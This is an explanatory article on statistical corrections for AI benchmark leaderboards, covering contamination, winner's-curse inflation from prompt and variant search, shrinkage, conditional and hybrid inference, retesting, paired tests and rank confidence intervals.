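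Rewriting the problems in AIME 2024, a US school mathematics contest, lowered the average score from 84.5% to 70.3%, and all 16 models did worse. Rewriting barely changed scores on GSM8K and Beyond-AIME, so familiarity with the original AIME problems most likely explains the drop. In two examples, a model solved the original problem but failed a new version because it reused a step that no longer applied.

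The agreement among the 16 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and every model faced the same two new versions of each. A few unusually hard rewrites would have lowered all the scores together. The larger fall on the older AIME set makes this explanation less likely, but 14 points is still a rough estimate. It also doesn't distinguish the effect of leaked answers from that of tuning, since developers may have used AIME 2024 to guide their work. Selection luck should contribute little, because the result is an average over 16 models rather than the winner's score.

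Benchmarks that regularly add new problems avoid most leaks, but their difficulty can change. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Zhixian Zhang, 2026) reports monthly scores on one such mathematics benchmark. Qwen3.5-397B solved 23.1% of the problems from December 2025 and 47.8% of those from January 2026, while GPT-OSS-120B went from 26.9% to 34.8%. A reader who saw only Qwen's scores might mistake the rise for a large improvement in the model. Their ranking also changed, with GPT-OSS ahead in December and Qwen ahead in the other three months.

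Tests of agents have the same problem. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay experiment, the agents' programs kept only a third of their advantage when tested on flights from a later year. The drop could come from tuning to the original data or from changes in what causes delays.

### Scores after a search for the best prompt

Even with one model, a developer may try dozens of prompts or small programs and report the best result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) studies this with two small models on three text-classification tasks and finds that the winning prompt's score is higher than its accuracy on fresh data.

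Zhang and colleagues simulate how quickly the effect grows when every prompt has the same true score of 59.6%. One developer tries a varying number of prompts on 500 questions, and a rival always tries three.

| Prompts tried | Excess in the best score | Chance of beating the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86% |
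| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

The developer who tries 50 prompts almost always appears to have the better system, even though the two systems are equally good. In a similar simulation with 50 equally good prompts, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the winner contained the true score only 49% of the time.

To correct such scores, Zhang and colleagues released a method called SIREN in May 2026 and revised the study in November. It works in six steps:

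1. The developer finishes the search and freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. The evaluator takes a separate pool of tasks and splits it randomly in half.
3. Each candidate's score on the first half determines its weight, with more weight for higher scores.
4. The evaluator scores every candidate on the second half and takes the weighted average.
5. The evaluator repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.
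6. For a confidence interval, the evaluator works out how much each task contributed to the estimate, both through the scores and through the weights, and randomly reweights the tasks 2,000 times. This doesn't require another search.

Each split sets the weights on one half of the tasks and measures performance on the other, so luck on the first half doesn't raise the result on the second. In the simulation with equal prompts, SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points.

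Zhang and colleagues then tried SIREN on MMLU-Pro, using pools of 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions. They tested 11 open-weight models with four search budgets, using either random search or DSPy, a library that optimises prompts automatically, which made 176 combinations across the two subjects. With random search, the winner's score exceeded SIREN's reference value by an average of 3.1 points on mathematics and 1.9 on law. With DSPy, the average gaps were 1.4 and 1.0 points. Judged against this reference, the winner's score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of the 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN.

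Most of this gap isn't luck. SIREN gives a candidate with score $s_i$, as a fraction, the weight

$$\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

and the main experiments set $\tau$ to 1. A prompt that scores 40% then gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. The reference value is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the best prompt should beat that average even without any luck.

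An appendix instead compares each method with its own target. By this measure, the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high on average, SIREN's average error was 0.24 points, and both were right about tuning in 165 of 176 cases. But this comparison treats each prompt's score on the full pool as its true score, so it counts any luck on those questions as ability. The 0.22 points measure only regret, the loss from sometimes choosing a worse prompt. If ten prompts were equally good, with scores near 30% and a correlation of 0.5 between their noise, the winner's score would be inflated by about 1.4 points. The real inflation is probably between 0.22 and 1.4 points.

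SIREN's default setting estimates the score of a weighted mix of prompts, which can differ slightly from the score of the single best prompt that a developer plans to use. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search ten times with one model on law questions and tested the results on 200 questions used in neither the search nor the weighting. The prompts that the search chose averaged 35.2%, and SIREN's weighted mix averaged 34.4%. A smaller $\tau$ would put more weight on the best prompt but make the confidence intervals less reliable. In a simulation with two nearly equal prompts, choosing only the higher scorer lowered the coverage of the 95% intervals to 89.8%, while giving both some weight kept it between 93.7% and 96.0%.

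## How can a winning score be corrected?

An evaluator can't observe how much luck raised a winning score, but can estimate it from the other scores on the leaderboard or from the number of attempts behind the win. The evaluator can also retest the winner on new tasks. These methods need different data, and in a close race their corrected scores for the same winner can differ by more than ten points.

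### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls every score towards the average, and pulls noisier scores further. It uses the formula given earlier for an entry's expected true score:

$$\text{estimate} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(x-m).$$

Here $x$ is the observed score, $s$ is its standard error, and $m$ and $\tau$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true scores of comparable entries.

The estimates can reverse the order on the leaderboard. Suppose comparable entries have a mean of 70 and a $\tau$ of 3. An entry that scores 78 with a standard error of 4 keeps 9/25 of its lead over the mean, so its estimate is 72.9. An entry that scores 76 with a standard error of 1 keeps 9/10 of its lead, so its estimate is 75.4 and it is the better choice.

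Evaluators rarely know $m$ and $\tau$, but they can estimate both from the leaderboard, an approach called empirical Bayes. The average observed score estimates $m$. The variance of the observed scores is roughly $\tau^2$ plus the average squared standard error, so subtracting that average from the variance gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. If the observed scores have a variance of 25 and each has a standard error of 4, the estimate is $25-4^2=9$.

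*Valuing Winners* warns that this estimate is unreliable with few entries. With seven entries, as on the Tau2 boards, a variance of 25 would have a standard error of about 14. The estimate of $\tau^2$ could then easily be zero, which would give every entry the same corrected score, or 20, which would keep more than half of each lead.

Shrinkage needs no extra adjustment for selection, but only if the assumed distribution of true scores is right. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) explains that the scores already determine who won, so knowing the winner adds no information to an estimate that makes full use of them. In the paper's simulations of choosing neighbourhoods with good prospects for children in the 50 largest US commuting zones, 95% intervals based on an assumed normal distribution of true values contained the true value as little as 1% of the time in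 some zones and just over 80% in others.

### Tweedie's formula

Tweedie's formula makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of true scores. Robbins reported it in 1956, and Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined it as a correction for selection. For normal noise with standard error $s$,

$$E[\text{true score} \mid x] = x + s^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\ln f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the density of observed scores, or how common scores near $x$ are.

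The proof is short. The density $f(x)$ is an average of normal curves, one centred on each possible true score $\mu$. Differentiating such a curve multiplies it by $(\mu-x)/s^2$, so

$$f'(x) = f(x)\,\frac{E[\mu \mid x]-x}{s^2},$$

and rearranging gives the formula. If the observed scores are normal with variance $\tau^2+s^2$, the slope of $\ln f$ is $-(x-m)/(\tau^2+s^2)$ and the result is ordinary shrinkage.

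In general, the correction depends on how quickly the number of entries falls as scores rise. If many entries are just below a score and few are above it, an entry with that score more likely belongs to the larger group below and had good luck.

The top of a leaderboard, however, has too few entries to measure the slope reliably. Suppose 12 entries score between 76% and 78%, four score between 78% and 80%, and each has a standard error of 1.8 points. The slope near 78% is roughly $\ln(4/12)/2$, or −0.55 per point, so the formula subtracts 1.8 points. Two more entries in the upper band would reduce the correction to 1.1 points, and two fewer would increase it to 2.9.

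*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists estimate the curve from effects measured across the whole genome. This gives them more data than an AI leaderboard provides, since even a large leaderboard has only a few hundred entries.

### Correcting for the fact of winning

Andrews and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require a distribution of true scores. Suppose entry A scores 80%, entry B scores 78%, and their noise is independent. If A had scored below 78%, B would have won. When A beats 78%, its scores therefore follow a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with no values below 78%.

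Let $\mu$ be A's true score, $s$ its standard error and $c$ the runner-up's score. The chance that A scores at most $x$, given that it wins, is

$$F(x;\mu) = \frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{s}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{s}\right)}.$$

The evaluator finds the $\mu$ that puts A's observed score at the median, where $F$ is 0.5. When A wins, this estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Setting $F$ to 0.975 and 0.025 gives the two ends of a 95% interval. The formula is the same with more entries, because the winner only has to beat the runner-up.

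These are the results when the runner-up scores 78% and each score has a standard error of 2 points:

| Winner's score | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional estimate | Conditional 95% interval | Hybrid 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.0% | 80.1 to 87.9 | 84.0 | 79.9 to 87.9 | 79.9 to 88.0 |
| 80.0% | 76.1 to 83.9 | 79.4 | 72.1 to 83.9 | 74.2 to 84.0 |
| 79.0% | 75.1 to 82.9 | 76.9 | 64.0 to 82.6 | 73.0 to 82.7 |
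| 78.2% | 74.3 to 82.1 | 64.5 | 4.4 to 80.3 | 72.2 to 80.4 |

The method hardly changes the score of a clear winner but gives absurd results in a close race. An entry with a true score of 64% would almost never score above 78%, but if it did, it would probably win narrowly. The method therefore has to treat a narrow win as compatible with a very low true score, however unlikely such a win was beforehand. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) describes the same problem for policies that barely pass a selection rule. In an exact tie, like the one at the top of SWE-bench Verified, the equation has no solution.

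Testing entries on the same tasks helps somewhat. If two entries have equal standard errors and their noise has a correlation of $\rho$, the general version of the method treats a lead of $d$ points as a lead of $d/(1-\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.36, a 1-point lead counts as about 1.6 points. The evaluator needs results on individual tasks to calculate these correlations.

To limit the interval's width, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method. They first calculate an interval wide enough to contain the winner's true score at least 99.5% of the time, whichever entry wins. It extends 3.0 standard errors either side of the score with two independent entries and 3.5 with ten. They then apply the conditional method but consider only true scores inside that interval. In the closest race in the table, this raises the lower end of the final interval from 4.4% to 72.2%.

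*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid gives up a guarantee for each winner separately, and its 95% guarantee holds only on average over all possible winners. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), the hybrid also still assumes normal noise with known or estimable correlations. Its single best estimate can be poor. In the closest race, that estimate is 72.4%, almost 6 points below the observed score, although the winner of two equally good entries would be inflated by only 1.1 points on average. The interval is therefore more useful than the estimate in such a race.

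In the neighbourhood data, the ordinary method estimated that children who grew up in the selected neighbourhoods ranked 12.25 percentile points higher in adult income than those in the average neighbourhood where families with housing vouchers lived. The hybrid estimate was 10.27 points and the conditional estimate was 8.19. The 95% intervals averaged 1.13 points wide with the ordinary method, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional method.

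Correcting every rank makes the problem worse, because most entries have close neighbours on both sides. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) applies this correction to a ranking of 50 areas by their estimated effect on children's later income. Cleveland was third with 0.124 and Fort Worth fourth with 0.121, each with a standard error of about 0.1. The conditional method changed these estimates to −2.53 and +1.18, and the hybrid method changed them to −0.28 and +0.46. Correcting a leaderboard whose entries are a few tenths of a point apart would give similarly unusable results.

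The method is more helpful when a clear winner disappoints in a retest. In the 1980s, a US trial called JOBSTART tested job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. The best site, in San Jose, raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. At 12 later sites that tried to copy the programme, participants earned $1,135 less than the comparison group.

Selection luck probably does not explain why San Jose's result failed to repeat, because San Jose was so far ahead that the corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues also calculated the range in which a repeat of the same programme should fall, and it contained only positive values, so the programme or its circumstances had probably changed. If a leaderboard winner's score falls on new tasks, evaluators could calculate the same kind of range to check whether the drop is too large for selection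 luck alone.

### Subtracting the luck of N trials

Finance has a correction based on the number of attempts. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above a safe rate, divided by how much the return varies. An analyst who tries many trading strategies on the same past prices will probably find one with a high ratio even if none of them works. Bailey and López de Prado's Deflated Sharpe Ratio (2014) therefore compares the best result with the highest ratio expected from $N$ worthless strategies, rather than with zero.

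They approximate that expected maximum, in standard deviations, as

$$(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right), \qquad \gamma\approx 0.577.$$

For 100 trials this gives 2.53, close to the exact $e_N$ of 2.51. The equivalent for a leaderboard is to subtract the expected luck from the winning score:

$$\text{estimate} = x - e_N\,s.$$

This correction requires the developer to disclose $N$, the number of variants it tested. On Arena, with 3,000 votes per variant, the correct amount to subtract is zero for a developer who tested one variant and 12.7 points for one who tested 27 identical variants. The exact number matters less when it is large. Reporting 20 variants instead of 40 changes the correction by 1.9 points, while reporting one instead of ten changes it by 9.8.

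The correction depends on how correlated the variants' noise is as well as how many variants there are, because noise they share doesn't affect which one wins. If 100 variants are tested on the same tasks and their noise has a correlation of 0.5, selection inflates the winning score about as much as it would with 16 independent variants. With a correlation of 0.9, it inflates the score less than it would with three independent variants. An evaluator who treated all 100 as independent would subtract far too much.

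A correction based on $N$ alone can also be too small when the developer learns from each score before making the next variant, because it doesn't account for this feedback. For example, the majority-vote attack on a yes/no test scored far above the best of its random lists.

Deflation also treats the winner's whole expected lead as luck. If the true scores of 27 Arena variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, luck adds only 3.8 points to the winner's score, but the formula subtracts 12.7. Disclosing all 27 scores solves this, because their spread shows how much the variants really differ. The evaluator can then shrink the winner's score towards the average of the 27. A developer that wants credit for a better variant therefore has a reason to publish the other scores.

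### Testing the winner again

The most direct correction is to run the winner on new tasks and report only the new score. Because the new tasks weren't used to choose the winner, the new score is right on average, regardless of how the noise is distributed, how many variants were tested or what the rivals' true scores are.

The winner must be retested on new tasks that are as difficult as the old ones. Rerunning it on the same tasks removes only the luck of the first run. The score may still be inflated because those tasks happened to suit the model, which accounts for most of the noise in the score of a consistent model such as GPT-6 Astra.

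Splitting an existing benchmark avoids the need for new tasks but makes the choice of winner worse, because less data is used to choose. In simulations based on the job-training trial, Andrews and colleagues used half of the data to pick a site and the other half to estimate its effect. The true benefit of the chosen site was on average $514 lower, a drop of more than a quarter, than when they used all the data to choose. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the results. SIREN uses the same principle with many random splits.

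A fresh evaluation on Arena requires new votes. Reaching a standard error of 3 points takes about 13,400 votes, several times the number most models have at launch.

Retesting only the winner corrects its score for luck but leaves the runner-up's score uncorrected, so a fair comparison requires retesting every serious contender. But choosing the winner by the retest scores is a new selection, and the winning score will again be too high. To report an unbiased score, the evaluator has to name the winner before the retest.

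A fresh score also measures only the chosen winner, which may not be the best entry on the board. Viakhirev and colleagues show that it underestimates the best true score on average by exactly the regret, which is the average gap between the best true score and the winner's. The fresh score suits a buyer who plans to use the winner, but a forecaster who wants to know the best ability available would need a slightly higher figure.

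### Four corrections on the same winners

Xu and colleagues also compared four corrections in their simulation of SWE-bench Verified, applying each to the same winners. Every simulated leaderboard had 472 tasks.

Two of the corrections are the $m$-out-of-$N$ bootstrap, which they used for their 14 real benchmarks, and the ordinary bootstrap. For shrinkage, they assumed the true scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0% and 100%, and fitted it to all the entries. For sample splitting, they picked the winner on one half of the tasks and measured how far its score fell on the other half. They averaged this drop over 200 splits and divided by $\sqrt{2}$ because the full board has less noise than either half.

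| Correction | Average amount subtracted | Average error left in the winner's score | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Shrinkage | 0.32 points | +1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.95 points | +0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| $m$-out-of-$N$ bootstrap | 1.20 points | +0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Sample splitting | 1.35 points | +0.06 points | 1.64 points |

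Sample splitting removed almost all of the average error, but its correction varied more from board to board, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points compared with 0.29 for the $m$-out-of-$N$ bootstrap. The bootstrap was therefore slightly more accurate for a single board, with a typical error 0.09 points lower (standard error 0.03).

Shrinkage removed only 22% of the average error, probably because many of the 173 entries are weak, which makes the noise small compared with the spread of scores across the whole board. For example, with a $\tau$ of 20 points, a standard error of 1.8 and a leader 35 points above the mean, the normal formula subtracts only 0.3 points from the leader's score. But luck decides first place among the few entries near the top, regardless of how far behind the weak ones are.

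Shrinking the winning score towards the average of the leading entries would subtract more, but if an evaluator picks that group by score, it includes entries that are there because of luck. Defining the group by release date is safer.

The comparison didn't include a retest on new tasks, but we can calculate its error. A retest on 472 new tasks would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so its typical error would be barely smaller than that of the uncorrected score and larger than that of any correction in the table. It would need about 700 new tasks to match the typical error of the $m$-out-of-$N$ bootstrap. A retest is still worthwhile because it needs few assumptions and can be combined with the old data. A weighted average of the bootstrap-corrected score and the 472-task retest would have a typical error of about 1.2 points.

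These results come from one simulated setting, and the bootstrap's developers designed the comparison. *Valuing Winners* tested similar corrections on simulated experiments with two treatments and found no method that was always best. To remove the average error in the winner's score, it recommends cross-fitting when the treatments are similar or moderately different, and no correction when one is far ahead. The bootstrap's performance depended heavily on the size of the draws. The uncorrected scores were best for choosing a treatment, but both treatments had equally large samples, so there were no differences in noise for shrinkage to correct for.

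### Does shrinkage punish breakthroughs and new models?

A developer whose model really is far better than the rest could object that shrinkage assumes such models don't exist. With a mean of 70 and a $\tau$ of 3, an entry that scores 90 with a standard error of 4 gets an estimate of 77.2. If the model's true score is 90, the formula has removed 12.8 points of a real 20-point lead over the mean.

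This objection is right about the normal distribution, under which a true score of 90 would be almost impossible. An evaluator who thinks breakthroughs happen should use a distribution that allows for them. Suppose 19 entries in 20 come from the distribution above, and the other comes from a wider distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 12. Bayes' rule then gives a 95% chance that the entry that scored 90 came from the wider distribution, and its estimate rises to 87.4. The estimate for the entry that scored 78 with the same standard error barely changes, from 72.9 to 73.1.

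Another objection is that new models lose more of their lead to shrinkage because they start with few votes. This reduction fades as votes arrive. If a model's Arena score is 50 points above the average of comparable models, and those models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20, shrinkage subtracts 11.6 points at 1,000 votes, 4.6 at 3,000 and 1.5 at 10,000. Shrinkage also raises the estimate for a new model that scores below the average.

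A winning score can be corrected by shrinking it towards the average score of comparable models, but the result depends on which models are chosen. Arena's board has 427 models, many of them old, and a new flagship model is not typical of that group. Shrinking its score towards the average of all 427 would usually make the estimate too low. The average of models released in the same few months is a fairer choice.

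Including the developer's past results might improve the estimates further, but it would give well-known companies a head start, which Arena tries to prevent by hiding models' names from voters. A leaderboard could reasonably accept slightly less accurate estimates to avoid this. Either way, publishing the observed score next to the estimate lets readers see how much the correction changed the score.

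### Which correction suits which leaderboard?

Shrinkage suits Arena and other leaderboards where some entries have far more data than others. It is the only one of these corrections designed to reorder entries to account for that difference, and it requires only the scores, their standard errors and a sensible comparison group. It does little on a benchmark where every entry is tested on the same tasks and the true scores are widely spread.

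For such a benchmark, the $m$-out-of-$N$ bootstrap is the better choice if the organisers publish every entry's result on every task. It accounts for shared luck without requiring a model of how the entries are related. When one entry is far ahead, the ordinary score needs little correction, and the hybrid interval can confirm this. Leaderboards with only a few entries and about 50 tasks have too little data for any calculation to be precise, so their organisers would do better to add tasks.

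If a developer chose its entry from private variants, the public scores alone can't show how much luck that choice added. The organisers can require the developer to disclose every variant's score, then shrink the winner's score towards the average. Or they can discard the test votes and score the winner again on new ones, which is safer if the developer adjusted its variants between tests.

A company about to sign a large contract should retest the two or three leading models on its own work. A score near 80% on 500 of the company's tasks would still have a standard error of 1.8 points, but it would not be inflated by the luck that helped a model lead the public ranking, and it would measure the work the company is paying for.

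## How can a leaderboard show which leaders cannot be told apart?

Before retesting the leading entries, a buyer has to decide which entries count as leading. The 95% confidence interval beside each score isn't enough to decide this, because it describes only one entry. The first-placed entry is the best only if it is better than every rival, so showing this on a board of 20 entries takes 19 comparisons. Ranking the whole board takes 190, one for each pair.

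### The cost of many comparisons

If all 20 entries are equally good and an evaluator tests every pair at the usual 5% significance level, luck alone will make an average of 9 or 10 of the 190 pairs seem to differ. Separate 95% intervals have the same weakness. If the entries' noise is independent, all 20 contain their true scores only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the tests. With 190 pairs, each test must meet a significance level of $0.05/190$, or 0.026%. The chance of at least one false claim is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% however the tests are related. However, a lead must then be at least 3.65 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of 1.96 times.

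Holm's 1979 correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. It uses p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large between two equally good entries. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Bonferroni's correction finds only the first difference, because every p-value must be below 0.0167, while Holm's finds all three.

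The looser thresholds still keep the chance of making any false claim to at most 5%. Suppose $k$ of the pairs are really equal. The evaluator can't make a false claim before reaching the smallest p-value among those $k$. At most $m-k$ tests come earlier, so the threshold at that point is at most $0.05/k$. The chance that any of the $k$ p-values is that low is at most $k \times 0.05/k$, or 5%.

### Paired tests on shared tasks

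Two intervals can overlap even when the data clearly favour one entry. Suppose entries A and B attempt the same 500 tasks, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 370 | 30 |
| A fails | 10 | 90 |

A scores 80% (interval 76.5% to 83.5%) and B scores 76% (interval 72.3% to 79.7%). If the two had faced separate tasks, A's 4-point lead would have a standard error of 2.6 points, and the scores of two equally good entries would differ by at least that much 13% of the time.

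But both entries faced the same tasks, and the 460 on which they got the same result don't show which is better. McNemar's test, from 1947, therefore uses only the other 40. If the entries were equally good, A and B would be equally likely to win each of those tasks. Forty fair coin tosses split 30 to 10 or more unevenly only 0.2% of the time, so A is very probably better.

Readers can't tell this from the totals alone. If A had won 80 of the disputed tasks and B had won 60, their scores would still be 80% and 76%, but a split at least that uneven happens about 11% of the time by chance. For readers to make such comparisons, the organiser has to publish each entry's result on each task.

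Whether two entries can be told apart also depends on how many entries the board compares. A p-value of 0.2% is convincing for two entries chosen in advance. But it is well above the 0.026% threshold that the Bonferroni correction sets for comparing every pair among 20 entries, so the same results would not separate A and B on a board of 20.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used paired tests on a leaderboard of 57 models. The task is to choose a word's meaning in context, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. The best model scored 95.6%, but the tests could not tell the top three model families apart. Where the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure, and such mistakes can decide the order of models this close. The researchers therefore had professional lexicographers review suspicious items, then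 changed 211 answers and removed 56 items.

### Which entries could be the best?

A reader who cares only about first place doesn't need to settle all 190 pairs. *The Leaderboard Lottery* recommends an older statistical method called multiple comparisons with the best, which returns the set of entries that could be the true winner. It needs only the results on individual tasks. A simple version works like this:

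1. Resample the tasks with an ordinary bootstrap, using the same draw for every entry.
2. Record how much the gaps between entries change from their values on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat many times, and find a margin $d$ that the largest change in favour of any rival exceeds in only 5% of the draws.
4. Keep every entry whose score is within $d$ of the highest score.

The margin protects the truly best entry, $b$. Its true score is at least as high as that of any rival $j$, so

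$$X_j - X_b \;\le\; \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_b,$$

where $X$ is an observed score and $\varepsilon$ its noise. The method can drop $b$ only if some rival is luckier by more than $d$, which should happen at most 5% of the time.

This takes less evidence than ranking every pair. The table compares the leads needed among 20 entries that score near 79% on the same 500 tasks. Their noise is assumed to be normal with a correlation of 0.36, so the gap between any two entries has a standard error of about 2.1 points.

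| Question | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| Do two entries chosen in advance differ? | 4.0 points |
| Can an entry be ruled out as the best of the 20? | 5.4 points |
| Do the two entries' separate 95% intervals fail to overlap? | 7.1 points |
| Which of all 190 pairs differ, with Bonferroni? | 7.5 points |

Requiring that two entries' intervals not overlap is nearly as strict here as correcting for all 190 pairs, but only by coincidence. The overlap rule doesn't adjust for the number of entries or for how much luck they share, so it can be too strict on one board and too lenient on another.

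*The Leaderboard Lottery* tested the method on data simulated to resemble six tasks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models with downloadable weights. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the model named as the winner was truly the best in only 0 to 58% of cases, depending on the task. The sets of possible winners contained 8 to 35 models and included the best one at least 95% of the time.

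These figures measure how often the board ranks the wrong model first, but not how much worse that model is than the best one. If 35 models are almost equally good, each will come first only about 3% of the time, but a reader who picks the wrong one still gets a model almost as good as the best. A large set may also include models that are several points worse than the best, which more tasks would rule out.

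### Confidence intervals for ranks

A developer in eighth place may want to know whether its entry could really be fifth or fifteenth. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, answer such questions by comparing entries in pairs. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they count the clear differences:

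$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \text{number clearly better}, \qquad \text{worst rank} = M - \text{number clearly worse},$$

where $M$ is the number of entries. Suppose five entries differ clearly whenever their scores are more than 4 points apart:

| Score | Clearly better entries | Clearly worse entries | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| 79% | 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
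| 77% | 1 | 0 | 2 to 5 |
| 74% | 3 | 0 | 4 to 5 |

First place here is secure, but the order of the next three entries is uncertain. Mogstad and colleagues use a correction that proceeds in steps, as Holm's does, and resamples the data to measure how closely the comparisons are related, so it is less strict when many of them are affected by the same chance variation. *csranks* (2024) introduces free software for the calculation.

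Such intervals tend to be less informative when there are more entries to rank. Mogstad and colleagues found that a ranking of countries by school test results was fairly robust at the top and bottom, and that the 50 largest US commuting zones had narrow rank intervals for social mobility. When they ranked all the zones, or smaller areas such as counties, the ranks became much less informative. The rankings of smaller areas resemble a leaderboard with hundreds of closely spaced entries.

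An evaluator also has to choose whether each interval should have a 95% chance of being right, or whether there should be a 95% chance that all of them are right at once. The first suits a developer who asks about one entry, and the second suits a published table. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) calculates both for Arena votes. In an example with five older models and about 55,000 votes, the rank intervals were narrow on short prompts, but on long prompts there was not enough evidence to put several of the models in order.

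Which model ranks first can depend on the subject as well as on luck. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that rankings differed substantially between MMLU subjects. A law firm can't tell from an interval for the overall average whether the leader is weaker than its rivals on legal questions.

### Leaderboards that people check all the time

All these methods assume that the evaluator fixes the number of tasks beforehand and looks at the results once. In practice, people watch the standings as results arrive and may stop when a winner seems clear. Each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference, and if the evaluator stops then, no later results can correct the mistake.

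In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models on 2,000 tasks. With a single planned look at the results and Holm's correction, 3 to 4% of runs produced at least one false claim of a difference between models. With 200 looks, this rose to 30% of runs with an exact McNemar test and 51% with a normal approximation.

Their alternative imagines a gambler who bets that A is better than B. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of it on every task. In the simplest version, for an unlimited supply of tasks, each result multiplies the money by

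$$1 + \lambda\,(A\text{'s result} - B\text{'s result}).$$

If A isn't better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the money can't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. This limit holds however often the evaluator checks, so they can check after each task and stop at any time.

Since nobody knows the best stake in advance, Khosravi and Huo average the holdings of five gamblers whose stakes, $\lambda$, range from 0.03 to 0.5. In the example where A won 30 of the disputed tasks and B won 10, the boldest gambler ends with 187 units and the most cautious with 1.8. The average is 49, enough to separate A from B if they are the only two entries. With 20 entries, there are 380 bets, counting each pair in both directions, so a Bonferroni correction would require 7,600 units.

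Khosravi and Huo make the correction less harsh by considering whole rankings. For each possible order of the entries, with ties allowed, they average the money from all the bets that should fail if that order were true. They discard the order once the average reaches 20, and report only what all the remaining orders agree on. The true order has at least a 95% chance of surviving, and if it does, everything they report is true. In the simulation with 200 looks, this method produced a false claim in 1.6% of runs. The number of possible orders grows from 13 for three entries to 545,835 for eight, so large leaderboards need a faster calculation, which may separate fewer pairs.

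Khosravi and Huo then applied the method to the results of 395 models on six benchmarks from the original Open LLM Leaderboard. They revealed the tasks in random order and checked the ranking after every 1%. The table shows how many pairs of models the method had put in order, counting only pairs whose scores differ on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Top 20 models, halfway | Top 20 models, at the end | All 395 models, halfway | All 395 models, at the end |
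|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 99% | 86% | 99.6% |
| HellaSwag | 49% | 96% | 77% | 99.2% |
| GSM8K | 22% | 96% | 78% | 98.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 17% | 82% | 55% | 97.0% |
| WinoGrande | 2% | 85% | 26% | 95.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 82% | 48% | 97.0% |

Most pairs among the 395 are far apart and easy to order, while the top 20 are close together. None of these runs produced a false claim. Halfway through, the method had ordered about as many pairs in the top 20 as the best method designed for a single look. It matched or beat that method on five benchmarks and trailed it by 4 percentage points on TruthfulQA.

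The high figures at the end are consistent with *The Leaderboard Lottery*, which could not separate dozens of models. The figures concern only the models' order on the full benchmark, which is known after the last task. *The Leaderboard Lottery* compares true scores, which are still uncertain at that point. The gambling method can compare true scores too, but it would then separate fewer pairs than the table shows.

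Evaluators can save a lot of computing by using a method that stays statistically valid when they check results during testing. If they want to know only which models are in the top three, they can stop testing each model once it's clear whether it belongs there. On MMLU, this took 6.2% of the computing needed to test all 395 models in full. The organisers must fix the list of models beforehand, though, so the method doesn't suit a leaderboard that adds new models every week. It also doesn't cover Arena's battles, for which Khosravi and Huo point to a separate method by Gu and colleagues.

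### Ranking by the ends of the intervals

Arena used to build uncertainty into the rank itself. An entry's rank was one plus the number of entries that were clearly better, meaning their whole intervals lay above its own. Only the upper end of the entry's own interval affected that count, so the rule in effect sorted entries by upper bound, with ties. Fewer votes meant a wider interval, a higher upper bound and often a better rank.

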